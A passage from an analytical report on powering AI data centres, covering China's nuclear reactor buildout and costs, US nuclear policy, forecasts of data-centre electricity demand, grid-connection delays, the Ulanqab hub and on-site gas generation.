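China approves about ten reactors a year, so factories and construction crews can go straight from one to the next. More than a decade ago, Chinese officials said the country could make eight full sets of reactor equipment a year. Vogtle and Flamanville, by contrast, were the first new projects in their countries for many years, so their builders had to find suppliers and train workers again.

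China imported its early reactors and made only the simpler parts. From about 2005 it also learned to make the complex, safety-critical ones. Liu and colleagues consider this the main reason for the fall in costs, and they found that plants with a larger share of Chinese parts cost less. That correlation is weak evidence on its own, because the Chinese share rose as crews gained experience and designs became more uniform. The prices of individual parts are stronger evidence, since some Chinese-made tubes, cranes and pumps cost half as much as imported ones.

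China's state companies borrow at low rates. A reactor costs a great deal to build and fairly little to run, so the interest rate matters almost as much as the construction cost. If a company repays $2,470 per kilowatt over 40 years and the reactor runs at 90% of capacity, the repayments come to about 1.4 cents per kilowatt-hour at 3% interest and 2.6 cents at 8%. For a plant that cost $15,000 per kilowatt, repayments at the higher rate would come to 16 cents, before fuel and staff. The Chinese government has also given the state companies stable prices for their electricity. In 2013 it set the price for new reactors at 0.43 yuan per kilowatt-hour, or about 7 cents at the time.

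Other countries could copy some of this. South Korea followed a similar approach and also brought its costs down. But a single project can't achieve the same savings, because most of them come from building the same reactor many times.

### Fuel, inland sites and small reactors

China's reactors need about 13,900 tonnes of uranium a year, a fifth of world demand. China mines only a small part of this and imports most of the rest, largely from Kazakhstan and from Chinese-owned mines in Namibia. At the same rate of use, the reactors under construction would need roughly another 8,500 tonnes a year, about an eighth of current world demand.

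New mines take years to open, so uranium could become more expensive. This probably won't hold the programme back before 2030, because fuel is a small part of the cost of nuclear power and a reactor runs for a year or more between refuellings. Uranium is also compact enough for a country to store several years' supply, which is impossible with gas and difficult with coal.

A shortage of sites may be a bigger problem, because China has no nuclear plants inland. Companies were due to start building plants at Xianning, Pengze and Taohuajiang, in central China, in 2011. After the Fukushima accident in Japan that March, the government stopped approving reactors until October 2012. It then resumed approvals on the coast, but the inland plants remained on hold. Officials worried that an accident could pollute a major river, and that cooling towers would take too much water from it in a drought.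 All eight reactors approved in July 2026 are in coastal provinces, according to Caixin's *Beijing Clears Eight New Reactors as China Accelerates Nuclear Buildout* (2026).

The Zhaoyuan plant may one day make inland plants easier to build. It is the first to cool Hualong One reactors with towers, each 203 metres high, instead of seawater. The towers remove the need for a coastal site, but they evaporate a lot of water, so droughts remain a concern.

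Safety is the other limit. In 2011 a government research office warned that the regulator had only about 1,000 staff and would need more than four times as many by 2020. International experts who reviewed the regulator in July 2025 found significant progress, but said staffing had to keep pace with the industry. The Fukushima accident in Japan led to a long halt in China's programme, and an accident in China would probably stop it for longer.

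Small reactors could get around the shortage of sites, and some technology companies hope to put them next to data centres. China's first, the Linglong One (also called the ACP100), is at Changjiang. It has a capacity of 125 MW, about a tenth of a Hualong One's, and should generate about 1 TWh a year, according to Global Times' *Powering the free trade port*.

Linglong One has been slow to build. Work began in July 2021, and CNNC expected it to take 58 months, but the reactor was still unfinished in November 2026, after 64 months. Zhangzhou 2, which has nearly ten times the capacity, took 62 months. The first reactor of a new type is usually slow to build, and later ones may be faster, but a data centre that needs 1 GW would require at least eight Linglong Ones.

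### What the United States has built and started

In May 2025 President Donald Trump signed four executive orders on nuclear power. The orders aim to quadruple American nuclear capacity, from about 100 GW to 400 GW, by 2050. They also call for ten large reactors under construction by 2030, 5 GW of extra capacity from upgrades to existing plants, and licensing decisions within 18 months. Another goal is for three test reactors to reach criticality, a self-sustaining chain reaction, by 4 July 2026.

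Patteson (2026) reports in *Trump celebrates nuclear developers who hit deadline for new reactors* that developers met the July goal. Four companies had done so by the deadline and seven by November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Seven Down, Three To Go* (2026). This is impressive for projects that mostly began less than a year earlier. But these were physics tests that produced no sustained power. One of the developers, Antares, plans to run its next reactor at full electrical power for six months in 2027.

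Progress on larger reactors is slower. In 2026 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission issued construction permits for two commercial plants of new types. It approved TerraPower's reactor at Kemmerer, Wyoming, in March and the Tennessee Valley Authority's planned small reactor at Clinch River later in the year, according to The Western Journal's *AI's Power Hunger Was Just Given a Nuclear Answer*. The government wants small reactors like the one at Clinch River running in the early 2030s.

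The US government announced $17.5 billion in loans for the ten large reactors in June 2026. Officials said construction could begin by 2030 and the reactors could start up in the mid-2030s, according to the Associated Press's *Trump Administration Unveils $17.5 Billion for 10 New Nuclear Reactors* (2026). The loans would cover only part of the total cost, which would be $175 billion at Vogtle's price per reactor or $30 billion at China's.

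Upgrades are the quickest way to get more nuclear power, because replacing turbines and other equipment can raise a plant's output without a new reactor. The US Department of Energy says it has already reached 96% of the 5 GW target, according to El Balad's *إدارة ترامب تعرض تمويلًا يصل إلى 5 مليارات دولارا لتحديث مفاعلات الطاقة*, which cites Bloomberg. That figure probably includes upgrades that owners have planned but not carried out. The department has offered Constellation, the largest American nuclear operator, up to $5 billion for upgrades that would add 1.1 GW. If Constellation used all of it, the upgrades would cost about $4,500 per kilowatt, nearly twice as much as a new reactor in China.

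Owners are also trying to restart three closed reactors. The furthest along is Palisades, an 800 MW plant in Michigan that shut in 2022. Its owner, Holtec, bought the plant to dismantle it, but federal and state governments have since put up about $3.1 billion in loans and subsidies, according to figures in The Nation's *Is America Headed Toward A New “Nuclear Golden Age”?*.

The Palisades restart is more than a year late. Inspectors found cracks in about 1,400 steam generator tubes. Then, in September 2026, a fuel assembly tipped 30 degrees after workers had placed it in the reactor, and they took a month to remove it, according to Michigan Public's *Fuel loading to resume at Palisades after workers remove damaged fuel assembly* (2026). By 30 November, Holtec had finished loading the fuel but had not restarted the reactor, according to World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown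 on road to restart* (2026). It has a contract to sell power from March 2027.

Technology companies are paying for the other two restarts. Microsoft agreed in 2024 to buy the output of an 835 MW reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania for 20 years. Google made a similar agreement in 2025 for Duane Arnold, a 615 MW plant in Iowa. The owners plan to have them running in 2027 and 2029, respectively.

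Most of the nuclear power technology companies have bought comes from plants that were already running. Amazon has a contract for 1,920 MW from the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, and Meta has one for the whole output of the Clinton plant in Illinois, about 1,100 MW. These contracts can keep an old plant open, but they don't add electricity to the grid. Several companies have also signed agreements for small reactors that don't exist yet, with most of the power due in the 2030s.

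If the three restarts and all the planned upgrades succeed, the United States will gain about 7 GW of nuclear capacity by around 2030, but it will add no large new reactors by then.

### How much AI the new reactors could power

The reactors under construction in China have a net capacity of about 38 GW. At a capacity factor of 90%, they would generate about 300 TWh a year:

**38 GW × 0.9 × 8,760 hours ≈ 300 TWh**

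The World Nuclear Association's gross figure of 43.3 GW would give about 340 TWh, but the plants would use some of that themselves.

At about 760,000 H100s per gigawatt, the 38 GW of reactors could power up to 29 million H100s, or slightly fewer when some reactors are shut for refuelling. Together, these chips would have nearly twice the computing power of all the AI chips delivered worldwide by late 2025. China would need to have that many chips and use all the reactors' electricity for AI.

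Many of the reactors will come too late for this decade. Most of those begun in 2025 will start up in 2030 or 2031, and those begun in 2026 will start up in 2031 or 2032. The World Nuclear Association expects about two thirds of the capacity under construction worldwide to be running by 2030. If the same is true of China, it will have about 98 GW in 2030, short of its 110 GW target. To reach the target, nearly every reactor under construction by the end of 2025 would have to be finished on time.

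China would then have added 36 to 48 GW of nuclear capacity from 2026 to 2030, enough to generate 280 to 380 TWh a year. Officials expect computing to need about 500 TWh more a year by 2030, and the whole economy about 3,000 TWh more. The new reactors could therefore supply more than half of the growth in computing's electricity demand, but only about a tenth of the growth in total demand. The second comparison is more realistic because data centres don't get priority for nuclear power. Nuclear's share of China's electricity would rise to about 6%.

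The reactors are also a long way from many of the data centres. They stand along the coast, from Liaoning in the north to Hainan in the south, while the government steers much of the country's new computing to inland hubs such as Inner Mongolia and Guizhou. Coastal reactors can still help indirectly. The coastal provinces import electricity from the interior, so a new reactor in Zhejiang or Guangdong reduces how much they need to import and leaves more for users inland.

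A few coastal places might use the power directly. Che Yu, an official at the Changjiang plant, said in Global Times' *Hualong One nuclear power unit goes commercial in Hainan* that Hainan now had enough electricity for a computing centre. He added that getting one depends on national planning.

China could also supply its data centres without new reactors by running its coal plants more, so the reactors make little difference to how much AI it can run. This decade, they will mainly reduce coal burning and pollution on the coast.

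The American additions are a fifth to a seventh as large as China's, but each gigawatt may matter more to AI because technology companies have reserved much of the new output for their data centres. Even so, 7 GW would supply only a few of the largest sites now planned.

Nuclear power could matter more to AI in the 2030s. If China keeps approving ten reactors a year, it will eventually add about 12 GW annually, enough to generate 95 TWh a year. Officials expect computing's electricity demand to grow by almost exactly that much each year until 2030. The reactors approved in July 2026 should start up in about 2033, a year or two before the first of the ten large American ones.

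## Getting power to Chinese data centres

China's computing centres used 170 TWh of electricity in 2025, or 1.6% of the national total. In May 2026 Wang Hongzhi, the head of the National Energy Administration, said he expected them to use about 800 TWh in 2030, around 6% of the total, according to 廖 (2026), in *去年全国算力中心总用电量1700亿千瓦时*. Averaged over a year, the increase is about 72 GW:

**(800 − 170) TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 72 GW**

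For comparison, all the world's AI data centres could draw about 30 GW at the end of 2025. Wang's figure is broader because it covers all computing, including storage and ordinary websites. It is also higher than the 500 TWh implied by the usual official estimate of 100 TWh a year, because Wang said "more than" 100.

China is adding enough firm capacity to supply its data centres, unless other demand grows and uses it up first. Delivering the power is harder because data centres cluster in a few places and companies build them faster than the grid can expand.

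### Why forecasts for 2030 differ

Most other forecasts are well below the official one. The lowest is from Selvaraju, Deng and colleagues at the consultancy Rystad Energy, in *China's data center capacity set to top 60 GW by 2030*. The Star's *China is building an AI future far from its biggest cities* (2026) gives BloombergNEF's forecast, and China Daily's *China's strong power capacity fuels AI boom* (2026) gives one from the Beijing Institute of Technology. Zhao, Fan and Han's *China’s AI Boom Is Rewiring Its Power Grid* (2026) gives a range from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a government research institute. Only the forecast from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie is close to the official figure, according to IET's *China data centres to use nearly three times UK total electricity*.

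| Forecaster | Use in 2025 (TWh) | Use in 2030 (TWh) | Share of China's electricity in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National Energy Administration | 170 | 800 | about 6% |
| Wood Mackenzie | – | 774 | about 6% |
| CAICT | 196 | 500–700 | up to 5.3% |
| Beijing Institute of Technology | – | 526 | 4.8% |
| BloombergNEF | about 131 | 329 | 2.4% |
| Rystad Energy | under 145 | 289 | 2.3% |

Forecasters' totals differ even for 2025, probably because they count different facilities, but this explains only a small part of the gap between their 2030 forecasts. If the official total grew as fast as BloombergNEF's, it would reach about 430 TWh by then. The other 370 TWh comes from faster expected growth.

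The official forecast implies growth of 36% a year, and BloombergNEF's implies 20%. BloombergNEF's rate is roughly that of 2025, when computing centres used 18% more electricity than in 2024, according to the state broadcaster CCTV. The official rate is closer to that of the first ten months of 2026, when internet data services, a narrower category, used 41% more than a year earlier.

Expectations have also risen quickly. People's Daily (2025) cited a forecast of just over 400 TWh for 2030, half the figure Wang gave a year later. BloombergNEF published its lower figure four months after Wang's speech, so rising expectations don't explain that gap. Rystad counted only projects that companies had already announced.

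Meeting the official forecast would require many projects that nobody has announced. Chinese data centres would have to draw 91 GW on average to use 800 TWh in a year. The research firm SemiAnalysis counts 24 GW in operation and another 50 GW under construction or announced, according to a Financial Times report summarised in Világgazdaság's *Kína elképesztő tempót diktál az AI-versenyben*. That total of 74 GW would fall short even at full power, and data centres don't run at full power all year. The Energy Administration also has a reason to guess high, since a power shortage would do more harm than a few unnecessary substations.

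### Sending power east and computing west

In 2022 about 80% of China's computing was in the east and 70% of its renewable energy was in the west, according to Irene and Nick's article *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake* in the newsletter ChinaTalk. China is trying to bring the two together by sending electricity to the cities and building data centres near the power stations.

Ultra-high-voltage (UHV) lines carry the electricity at 800,000 volts or more, which keeps losses low over thousands of kilometres. Doubling the voltage halves the current needed for the same power, and because the heat lost in the wire rises with the square of the current, this cuts losses by three quarters. A typical Chinese direct-current UHV line carries about 8 GW.

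*China or US, who has the ticket to the finals* (Li, 2026) cites State Grid figures showing that China had 43 ultra-high-voltage lines in July 2026 and that its regions could exchange more than 380 GW. That is about a quarter of the country's record peak demand. In a shortage, however, provinces could send one another only about 80 GW of spare power in 2025, probably because long-term contracts already commit most of the lines' capacity. The government expects that spare power to reach 120 GW by 2030.

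An ultra-high-voltage (UHV) line doesn't guarantee power for any particular data centre. It feeds the eastern grid, where the data centre competes with other users for electricity, and local substations still have to deliver it.

China's programme to move computing west, "East Data, West Computing", began in 2022. The government chose eight regions as national computing hubs. Inner Mongolia, Ningxia, Gansu and Guizhou are in the less populated interior. The other four surround big cities: Beijing–Tianjin, Shanghai, Guangzhou–Shenzhen and Chengdu–Chongqing. Hub status attracts investment and gives companies better access to networks, but it also brings targets for efficiency and clean power.

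Under the plan, data centres near the cities handle work that needs an immediate response, such as autonomous driving, while remote ones store data and train AI models. Training suits remote sites because the chips exchange data mainly with one another and no user is waiting for a response.

Distance adds little delay. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre, so every 100 km between a user and a data centre adds at least 1 millisecond to the round trip. Ulanqab, in Inner Mongolia, is about 350 km from Beijing, so the minimum delay is 3.5 milliseconds. The actual delay is about 4, according to Caixin Global's *How a Windswept City in North China Became an AI Powerhouse* (2026). Guangzhou is about 2,000 km from Ulanqab, so the minimum there is 20 milliseconds. That might matter to a stock trader or a self-driving car, but a chatbot often takes several hundred milliseconds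 to start its answer, so its user wouldn't notice 20 more.

Zhao and colleagues are more pessimistic, and write that moving inference out of the east is nearly impossible. Yet they also describe a test that shows some inference can move. In December 2025, State Grid and China Telecom moved inference tasks on 104 AI chips from Shanghai to Fujian province, hundreds of kilometres away, in three minutes without interrupting the service.

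The volume of data and the cost of sending it may be bigger obstacles than latency. An executive told Zhao and colleagues that sending a training dataset from east to west over the network could take months, so companies sometimes transport hard drives instead. Network charges can also exceed the savings on electricity. Skilled staff are also harder to find in the west, since most of China's data centre workers live in the east.

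Irene and Nick argue that the programme has mostly pushed computing to the outskirts of rich eastern cities. CAICT's 2025 ranking of provinces by computing capacity supports this view. Hebei, which surrounds Beijing, ranks first, followed by Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia.

BloombergNEF found that more than half of China's planned data centre capacity is in the north and north-west, and expects that region to become the largest source of computing by 2028. Over the past three years, electricity use at the Inner Mongolia hub grew by an average of 66.5% a year, compared with 33.3% at the hub around Beijing, an Energy Administration report found. But much of this growth is within a few hundred kilometres of Beijing, so companies are moving north more than to the far west.

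### Using surplus wind and solar power

Grids in western China often have more wind and solar power than they can use or send elsewhere, so operators switch some of it off, which is called curtailment. Two research groups estimated that China wasted enough green electricity in the first half of 2026 to power Mexico for a year, according to a CNN report carried by the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3. Mexico uses roughly 300 TWh a year, which would be close to a fifth of what Chinese wind and solar farms could have generated in those months. The estimate may be too high, but even a third of it would exceed half of what China's computing centres used in all of 2025.

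The government wants data centres to absorb some of the surplus electricity. *Are Data Centers the Solution to China's Renewables Excess Capacity?* (Ma, 2026) notes that the previous energy plan treated data centres as infrastructure to build, while the plan of June 2026 treats computing as a source of electricity demand that planners should connect to clean power. Ma also points out that the largest data-centre clusters are in regions with high curtailment.

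A data centre can't run on surplus power alone. Suppose a region has spare solar power for four hours around midday. A data centre that draws 1 GW would use 4 GWh of it a day and need 20 GWh from other sources. In Inner Mongolia, much of that would come from coal.

Some data centres have direct links to wind or solar farms. The owner builds a dedicated line, which avoids some grid fees and can reduce demand on local substations. In May 2026 the government allowed individual wind or solar projects to each supply several users this way and gave priority to computing, according to Huanqiu, a state-run news site.

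Direct links also help companies meet the rule that new data centres at the hubs must get more than 80% of their electricity from renewable sources. Purchased green certificates count towards that share too, so a data centre can comply while using coal power at night.

Investors have sometimes overestimated these projects. In May 2026 the state-owned Datang group opened a 500 MW solar farm to supply a computing park at Zhongwei, in Ningxia. Shares in its subsidiary Datang International rose more than 130% in a month, although the subsidiary warned that it had no such project in operation.

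Direct links are part of a wider policy called "computing and power coordination". Under it, officials plan data centres and substations together, steer companies towards places with spare power, and encourage them to run less urgent work when electricity is plentiful. Builders in Shaoguan, a data-centre cluster in Guangdong, tried to finish a substation four months early so that new servers wouldn't have to wait for it, CCTV reported in July.

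### What Ulanqab has built so far

Companies are building or planning 89 data centres in Ulanqab, a city of fewer than two million people. They have committed to about 15 GW of computing capacity there, according to a Financial Times report by Olcott and Wu, which Al Bayan carried in Arabic. That is half the power capacity of all the world's AI data centres at the end of 2025.

Both figures are uncertain. The 89 seems to be a count of signed agreements. Toyo Keizai's *｢AIデータセンター｣が中国･内モンゴルの草原地帯に集積する背景* reports that the city government listed 84 at the end of 2025, and UA.News' *Ulanqab signs 109 computing center projects* reports that Channel NewsAsia has since counted 109. The 15 GW comes from an unnamed executive at a large company in the area.

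Electricity use is a better guide to how much capacity is running. Ulanqab's data services used 4 TWh in the first half of 2026, up 85% from a year earlier, according to Caixin Global. That is an average of about 0.9 GW, or 6% of the 15 GW.

Satellite images show the same pattern of fast growth from a small base. According to Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* (2026), one of the city's larger sites has about 221 MW of IT power, with 700 MW expected in late 2027. Its first buildings each took about a year from land clearing to operation, and a later group will probably take about two years.

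Ulanqab's main attraction is electricity, which costs less than half as much as in Beijing. Inner Mongolia had 117 GW of wind capacity in June and about 130 GW of fossil-fuel plants. David Fishman, the analyst who believes China has a large surplus of capacity, told the Financial Times that the region may have the biggest local surplus in the world. Western Inner Mongolia's grid company is separate from State Grid, and the authorities have let some projects build power plants with direct lines to data centres. The cold climate, with an average temperature of 4.3°C, reduces the power needed for cooling.

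Water may become a problem, because the city often has droughts. Its data centres used 1.54 million cubic metres in 2025, or 0.33% of the city's total. But if 15 GW of data centres ran all year and used water at the same rate, they would need very roughly 40 million cubic metres, or about 8%. The city could still allocate about 30 million cubic metres of treated wastewater a year.

### How the Galaxy campus gets its power

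Envision, a wind turbine maker, opened part of its Galaxy campus in Ulanqab in August 2026. Envision (2026) says the campus is designed to grow to more than 2 GW and hold up to a million AI chips. The open part has a capacity of 120 MW, and two Chinese technology companies have taken it, according to Enerdata's *Envision commissions 2 GW AI data centre in Inner Mongolia (China)* (2026).

SemiAnalysis visited the Galaxy campus in September and reported a plan for 800 MW of IT power by the end of 2027, according to Tom's Hardware's *China builds massive 800-megawatt AI data center campus to rival US Stargate*. This would make the campus about as large as OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas. The first phase took less than a year to build, but Galaxy would have to grow more than sixfold in little over a year to meet the plan.

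Envision has 420 MW of wind turbines for the first two phases, which should need 240 MW. Ulanqab is very windy, and *China Is Building a Massive AI Data Center to Rival America's Stargate* (Edison, 2026) gives a capacity factor of 35% to 40% for turbines there. The figure for China as a whole is 22%. The turbines should therefore produce 147 to 168 MW on average, or 61% to 70% of what the two phases need. Envision is aiming for more than 60%, which is possible if it wastes very little of the wind power.

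The difficulty is that output varies with the wind. In a strong wind the turbines make 180 MW more than the campus can use, and in calm weather they make almost nothing. Envision put its two wind farms 80 km apart to reduce the risk of both stopping at once. It is also adding batteries that can run at full power for four hours. Batteries that could supply the campus's full 240 MW for that long would hold 960 MWh, and covering two days without wind would take twelve times as much.

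Galaxy therefore needs other power sources that can supply nearly its full load, even though those sources may provide only 30% to 40% of its electricity over a year. The wind farms save fuel and grid fees but do little to reduce the firm capacity the region needs. Extending the arrangement to all 800 MW would take about 1.4 GW of wind turbines.

In one 5 MW hall, Envision is also testing electronic transformers that convert the 10,000-volt supply straight to 800-volt direct current for the server racks. This removes several conversion steps and should reduce losses, but SemiAnalysis did not report by how much.

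### How long a grid connection takes

Some analysts believe China has no serious problem supplying AI with power. In *AI's Bottleneck Is Power. The US and China Feel It Differently*, ruima writes that China has effectively "solved" the problem for the near term. The article cites an estimate from the bank Macquarie that AI's power needs in China by 2030 will equal only 1% to 5% of the power the country added in the previous five years. For the United States, the figure is 50% to 70%.

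The official forecast gives a similar percentage. The extra 72 GW is about 4% of the roughly 1,700 GW of capacity that China added between 2021 and 2025. But much of that capacity was wind and solar, which on average generate far less than their full capacity. If all 1,700 GW ran at the average output of the plants China added in 2025, the share would be nearer a fifth. China can still meet the demand, but less easily than Macquarie's figures suggest.

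Data centres can also wait years for a grid connection, which national totals don't show. Wang Zesen, a researcher at State Grid Jibei, which runs the grid in northern Hebei, said that connecting to a substation of 220,000 volts or more takes at least three to five years "even in the fastest case". Data centres already use more than 10% of the area's electricity, he said in Yicai Global's *China's Power-Hungry AI Data Centers Could Help Ease Grid Strain, Experts Say* (2026).

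Wang's estimate comes from one of the busiest areas for data centres, but grids elsewhere are under similar strain. Zhao and colleagues report that a large computing centre takes 8 to 24 months to build, while a new substation takes three to five years. In Datong, a coal city west of Beijing, computing accounts for 26% of the load on the local grid. Beijing Daily reports that data centres in Zhangjiakou, in northern Hebei, used 9.5 TWh in 2025, over 50% more than the year before.

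Data centres in Ulanqab can still open within 12 to 18 months, probably because many of them use substations with spare capacity or because the grid company started building before they arrived. Smaller sites can also connect at lower voltages. The long wait applies where companies have used up the spare capacity and need a new high-voltage substation, which will happen more often as more gigawatt campuses arrive.

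Speed to power, the time from deciding to build a data centre to having electricity for it, can range from about a year in parts of China with spare capacity to several years in crowded ones. China's large supply of electricity shortens the wait only where the grid company has also built the substations.

Grid companies also struggle to predict how much power a data centre will use. Some centres reach 80% of their capacity right away, while others stay at 10% to 20% for years. The grid company can measure how much power a centre draws but can't see what computing work it is doing. If the company builds a large substation for a data centre that stays half empty, it may never recover the cost.

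Grid stability is a further concern in northern Hebei, where wind, solar and other renewables make up more than 81% of generating capacity. Large spinning generators in conventional plants help steady a grid when demand changes suddenly, but wind and solar farms connect through electronic converters, which usually help less. Zhao and colleagues report that a gigawatt data centre's demand can jump by 10 MW within a millisecond.

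### Data centres that can reduce their demand

A data centre is easier to connect to the grid if it can use less power at busy times, either by postponing work that isn't urgent or by switching to its own batteries. During an evening peak in August 2026, 11 computing centres in northern Hebei together cut their demand by 100.64 MW in under ten minutes, World Journal reported, citing CCTV. It was the first Chinese trial of this kind above 100 MW.

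The trial's 100 MW was less than a tenth of the load of data centres in Zhangjiakou alone, which drew an average of about 1.1 GW in 2025. But if computing across China grows to use 800 TWh a year, cutting its average demand by a similar 9% would free about 8 GW, as much as a typical UHV line carries.

Other trials were much smaller. Moving computing from Shanghai to Fujian saved 50 kW. In September 2026 two data centres in Wuhan offered 15 MW through a virtual power plant, which is software that coordinates many users and small generators as one power station. In Guangdong, three telecom data centres now adjust some of their work to the price of electricity.

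Companies can't offer unlimited flexibility in their power use, because AI chips are expensive and earn nothing while idle. Training is the easiest work to pause, but pausing it delays the model. Cutting demand makes most sense for a few hours a year when the grid is close to its limit.

### What happened to the idle data centres

In early 2025 Chinese state media reported that local governments had built many computing centres without enough customers. Science and Technology Daily described a centre more than 20 km outside a western city, where companies had filled less than half of the racks and the installed servers were in use less than 30% of the time. Irene and Nick, who cite the report, note that China had almost 150 such centres operating in late 2024 and nearly 400 more under construction or planned.

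China was using only about 30% of its AI computing capacity in July 2025, according to Asia Financial's *Subsidies And Homegrown Tech*. CAICT put the 2025 figure at 36.8%, according to Xataka's *Donde antes había vacas y patatas, hoy hay centros de datos*. Many remote centres had few local customers and lacked the staff to run large AI systems.

The government had tried to prevent data centres from being underused. In a 2024 action plan, it told cities not to plan new clusters if their existing racks were less than half full. BloombergNEF reports that large projects now need national approval. Officials also planned to link underused centres with Huawei networking technology and sell their spare computing, according to Tom's Hardware's *$37 billion 'Stargate of China' project takes shape*.

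By March 2026, demand in China had grown to 140 trillion tokens (the small pieces of text that AI models process) a day, more than 1,000 times as many as in early 2024. The Financial Times found that rents for AI chips were rising and that oversupply no longer looked like a serious danger.

In June 2026, Zhao and colleagues reported that some data centres were still at 10% to 20% of capacity, and CNN mentioned concerns about "ghost" data centres in rural areas. More electricity wouldn't help a centre whose chips are old or too few to run a large model. It can stay idle while customers elsewhere pay more for good chips.

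## What limits power for data centres in the United States and Europe

American data centres used 192 TWh of electricity in 2024, or 4.7% of the national total, and could use 649 TWh in 2030, or 11.8%. These are the latest estimates from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, a US government research centre. *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report* (Smith, Hubbard and colleagues, 2026) bases them on shipments of chips and servers and the power each machine draws. The range for 2030 is 521 to 843 TWh, and the largest single uncertainty is how heavily inference servers will be used.

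China's government expects its computing centres to use somewhat more, about 800 TWh, but that would be only about 6% of China's electricity.

Other American forecasts are close to the laboratory's. *Data Centers Could Consume Up to 17% of U.S. Electricity by 2030* (2026), from the non-profit energy research institute EPRI, gives a range of 9% to 17%. For Virginia, where data centres already use about a quarter of the electricity, the forecast is 39% to 57%.

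Estimates of current use vary more. The Energy Institute counted nearly 313 TWh in 2025, according to Canary Media, while the research firm Gartner expects 204 TWh in 2026, according to a post on SoylentNews. The two organisations probably count different facilities.

Data centres typically reserve about twice as much grid capacity as they use on average, because they need room for backup systems and maintenance. Smith and colleagues therefore convert 649 TWh, an average of 74 GW, into 148 GW of grid connections. Reaching that total would require adding 17.4 GW a year from 2024 to 2030. The United States has never connected more than 7.1 GW in one year, according to BloombergNEF findings reported in Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*.

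The best-known estimates of the resulting shortfall come from the bank Morgan Stanley. It compares the power that data-centre developers will want by 2028 with what they can get, including from workarounds such as on-site gas. 自由財經's *2028年美電力缺口需「44座核電廠」補填* reports the bank's November 2025 estimate, and Scenari Economici's *Allarme di Morgan Stanley* reports its October 2026 estimate.

| Through 2028 | November 2025 estimate (GW) | October 2026 estimate (GW) |
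|---|---|---|
| Power that developers want | 69 | 116 |
| Shortfall before workarounds | 44 | 70 |
| Shortfall after workarounds | 13 | 43 |
| Power that developers can get | 56 | 73 |

The last row is the difference between the first and third. Moving some computing to Asia would reduce the latest shortfall from 43 GW to 38 GW.

The shortfall that Morgan Stanley forecasts more than tripled in a year, even though the supply it expects grew by about 30%. Its forecast of demand grew faster, partly because the bank began counting ordinary data centres and equipment it had left out before. The shortfall means that developers will finish some projects late, move them abroad or never build them, not that there will be blackouts.

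### Why annual generation isn't the problem

American power plants could generate much more electricity each year than they do. Coal plants ran at 42% of capacity in 2023, down from 61% in 2014, according to *The Electricity Supply Bottleneck on U.S. AI Dominance*, a 2025 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS. At the 2014 rate, the 188 GW coal fleet would generate about 310 TWh more a year. That is two thirds of the growth in data centres' electricity use that the Berkeley researchers expect by 2030.

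Existing gas and coal plants in the United States may run more to supply data centres. They do in the high-demand scenario in Rhodium Group's *The Impacts of Rising Electricity Demand from Data Centers on US Energy* (2026), because few new power plants can open before 2030.

The difficulty comes at the hour of highest demand, when most of those plants are already running. PJM, which runs the largest American grid, rates each type of plant by the share of its capacity that the grid can count on at such times. Nuclear plants get 95%, coal 84%, gas 78%, onshore wind 34% and solar 13%. Gas scores below coal because winter storms can interrupt its fuel supply. On these ratings, a utility that closes 1 GW of coal needs about 6.5 GW of solar to replace it at the peak.

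CSIS applied PJM's ratings to the whole United States and found that, although nameplate capacity had grown by 172 GW since 2010, to 1,318 GW, firm capacity had stayed flat or fallen. This caused few problems while demand was also flat. CSIS argues that the country now has effectively no spare capacity, and that every new gigawatt of data centres needs a new gigawatt of firm capacity in the same region.

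Texas's main grid has spare capacity for much of the year, but its operator forecasts that it won't be able to meet demand in the summer of 2028. In 2024, 42% of the grid's capacity went unused half the time, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026).

Transmission lines are a separate limit. When a line is full, the grid operator has to run an expensive plant near the customers even if a cheaper one is idle at the other end. A data centre near those customers can't use the idle plant's power either. This congestion and similar inefficiencies cost American grids $11.5 billion in 2023.

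### Where a project waits

A developer first asks the utility for a connection. Engineers then simulate the grid at peak demand with the data centre attached, to find which lines and transformers it would overload. Once the developer knows what the upgrades would cost, it decides whether to go ahead.

Grid connection studies take a long time because so many developers request them. Grid operators generally take requests in the order they arrive and charge little to apply, so developers apply for several sites and build on one. By October 2025, developers had asked to connect 143.5 GW of data centres in Texas, where the record for total demand is 85.9 GW. When a developer withdraws, the utility may have to repeat the studies for projects further back in the queue, because those studies were based on upgrades that will no longer be built.

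New power plants also queue to connect to the grid, which can delay data centres in regions that need more firm capacity before they can accept new customers. The median plant waited less than 20 months in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. Works in Progress reports that developers have withdrawn 72% of the connection requests made since 2000.

Once the developer has signed an agreement, the utility has to build the upgrades. Large transformers are the slowest part. Horton (2026) reports in *AI is going to run out of power* that high-voltage models have recently taken five years or more to arrive. Factories make them to order and can't easily expand. Manufacturers are also wary of expanding because demand collapsed after the last American building boom, and the Swiss-Swedish company ABB cut 10% of its transformer staff in 2005. Circuit breakers and the special steel inside transformers are also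 scarce.

A developer that wants its own gas plant also has to wait for new turbines. Newkirk and colleagues cite waits of four to seven years, depending on the model. Once the turbine arrives, the plant can take as little as a year to build. Labour may soon be another limit, since Morgan Stanley estimates that American crews can install only 10 to 20 GW of gas plants a year.

The project also needs permits for its buildings, generators and water use, and local officials or voters can stop it even when power is available.

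Some of the delays in getting power to a data centre overlap, so the total wait is less than their sum. In Northern Virginia, the world's largest data-centre market, the wait for power has reached seven years, according to CSIS. In China, a large new connection takes at least three to five years in crowded northern Hebei, but a new site in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia, can still open within 18 months.

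### Generating power on site

Gas turbines have been the fastest way to avoid the queue for a grid connection. When Musk's company xAI opened its first Memphis data centre in 2024, the grid could reportedly supply only 8 MW, so xAI installed 422 MW of gas turbines. Ostrovsky notes that xAI brought 140 MW of data centre capacity online in 122 days.

Small turbines burn more fuel for each unit of electricity than a large power plant does, and they pollute the air nearby. Researchers at the University of Tennessee found that nitrogen dioxide, which can aggravate lung disease, spiked in Memphis neighbourhoods near the site after the turbines arrived.

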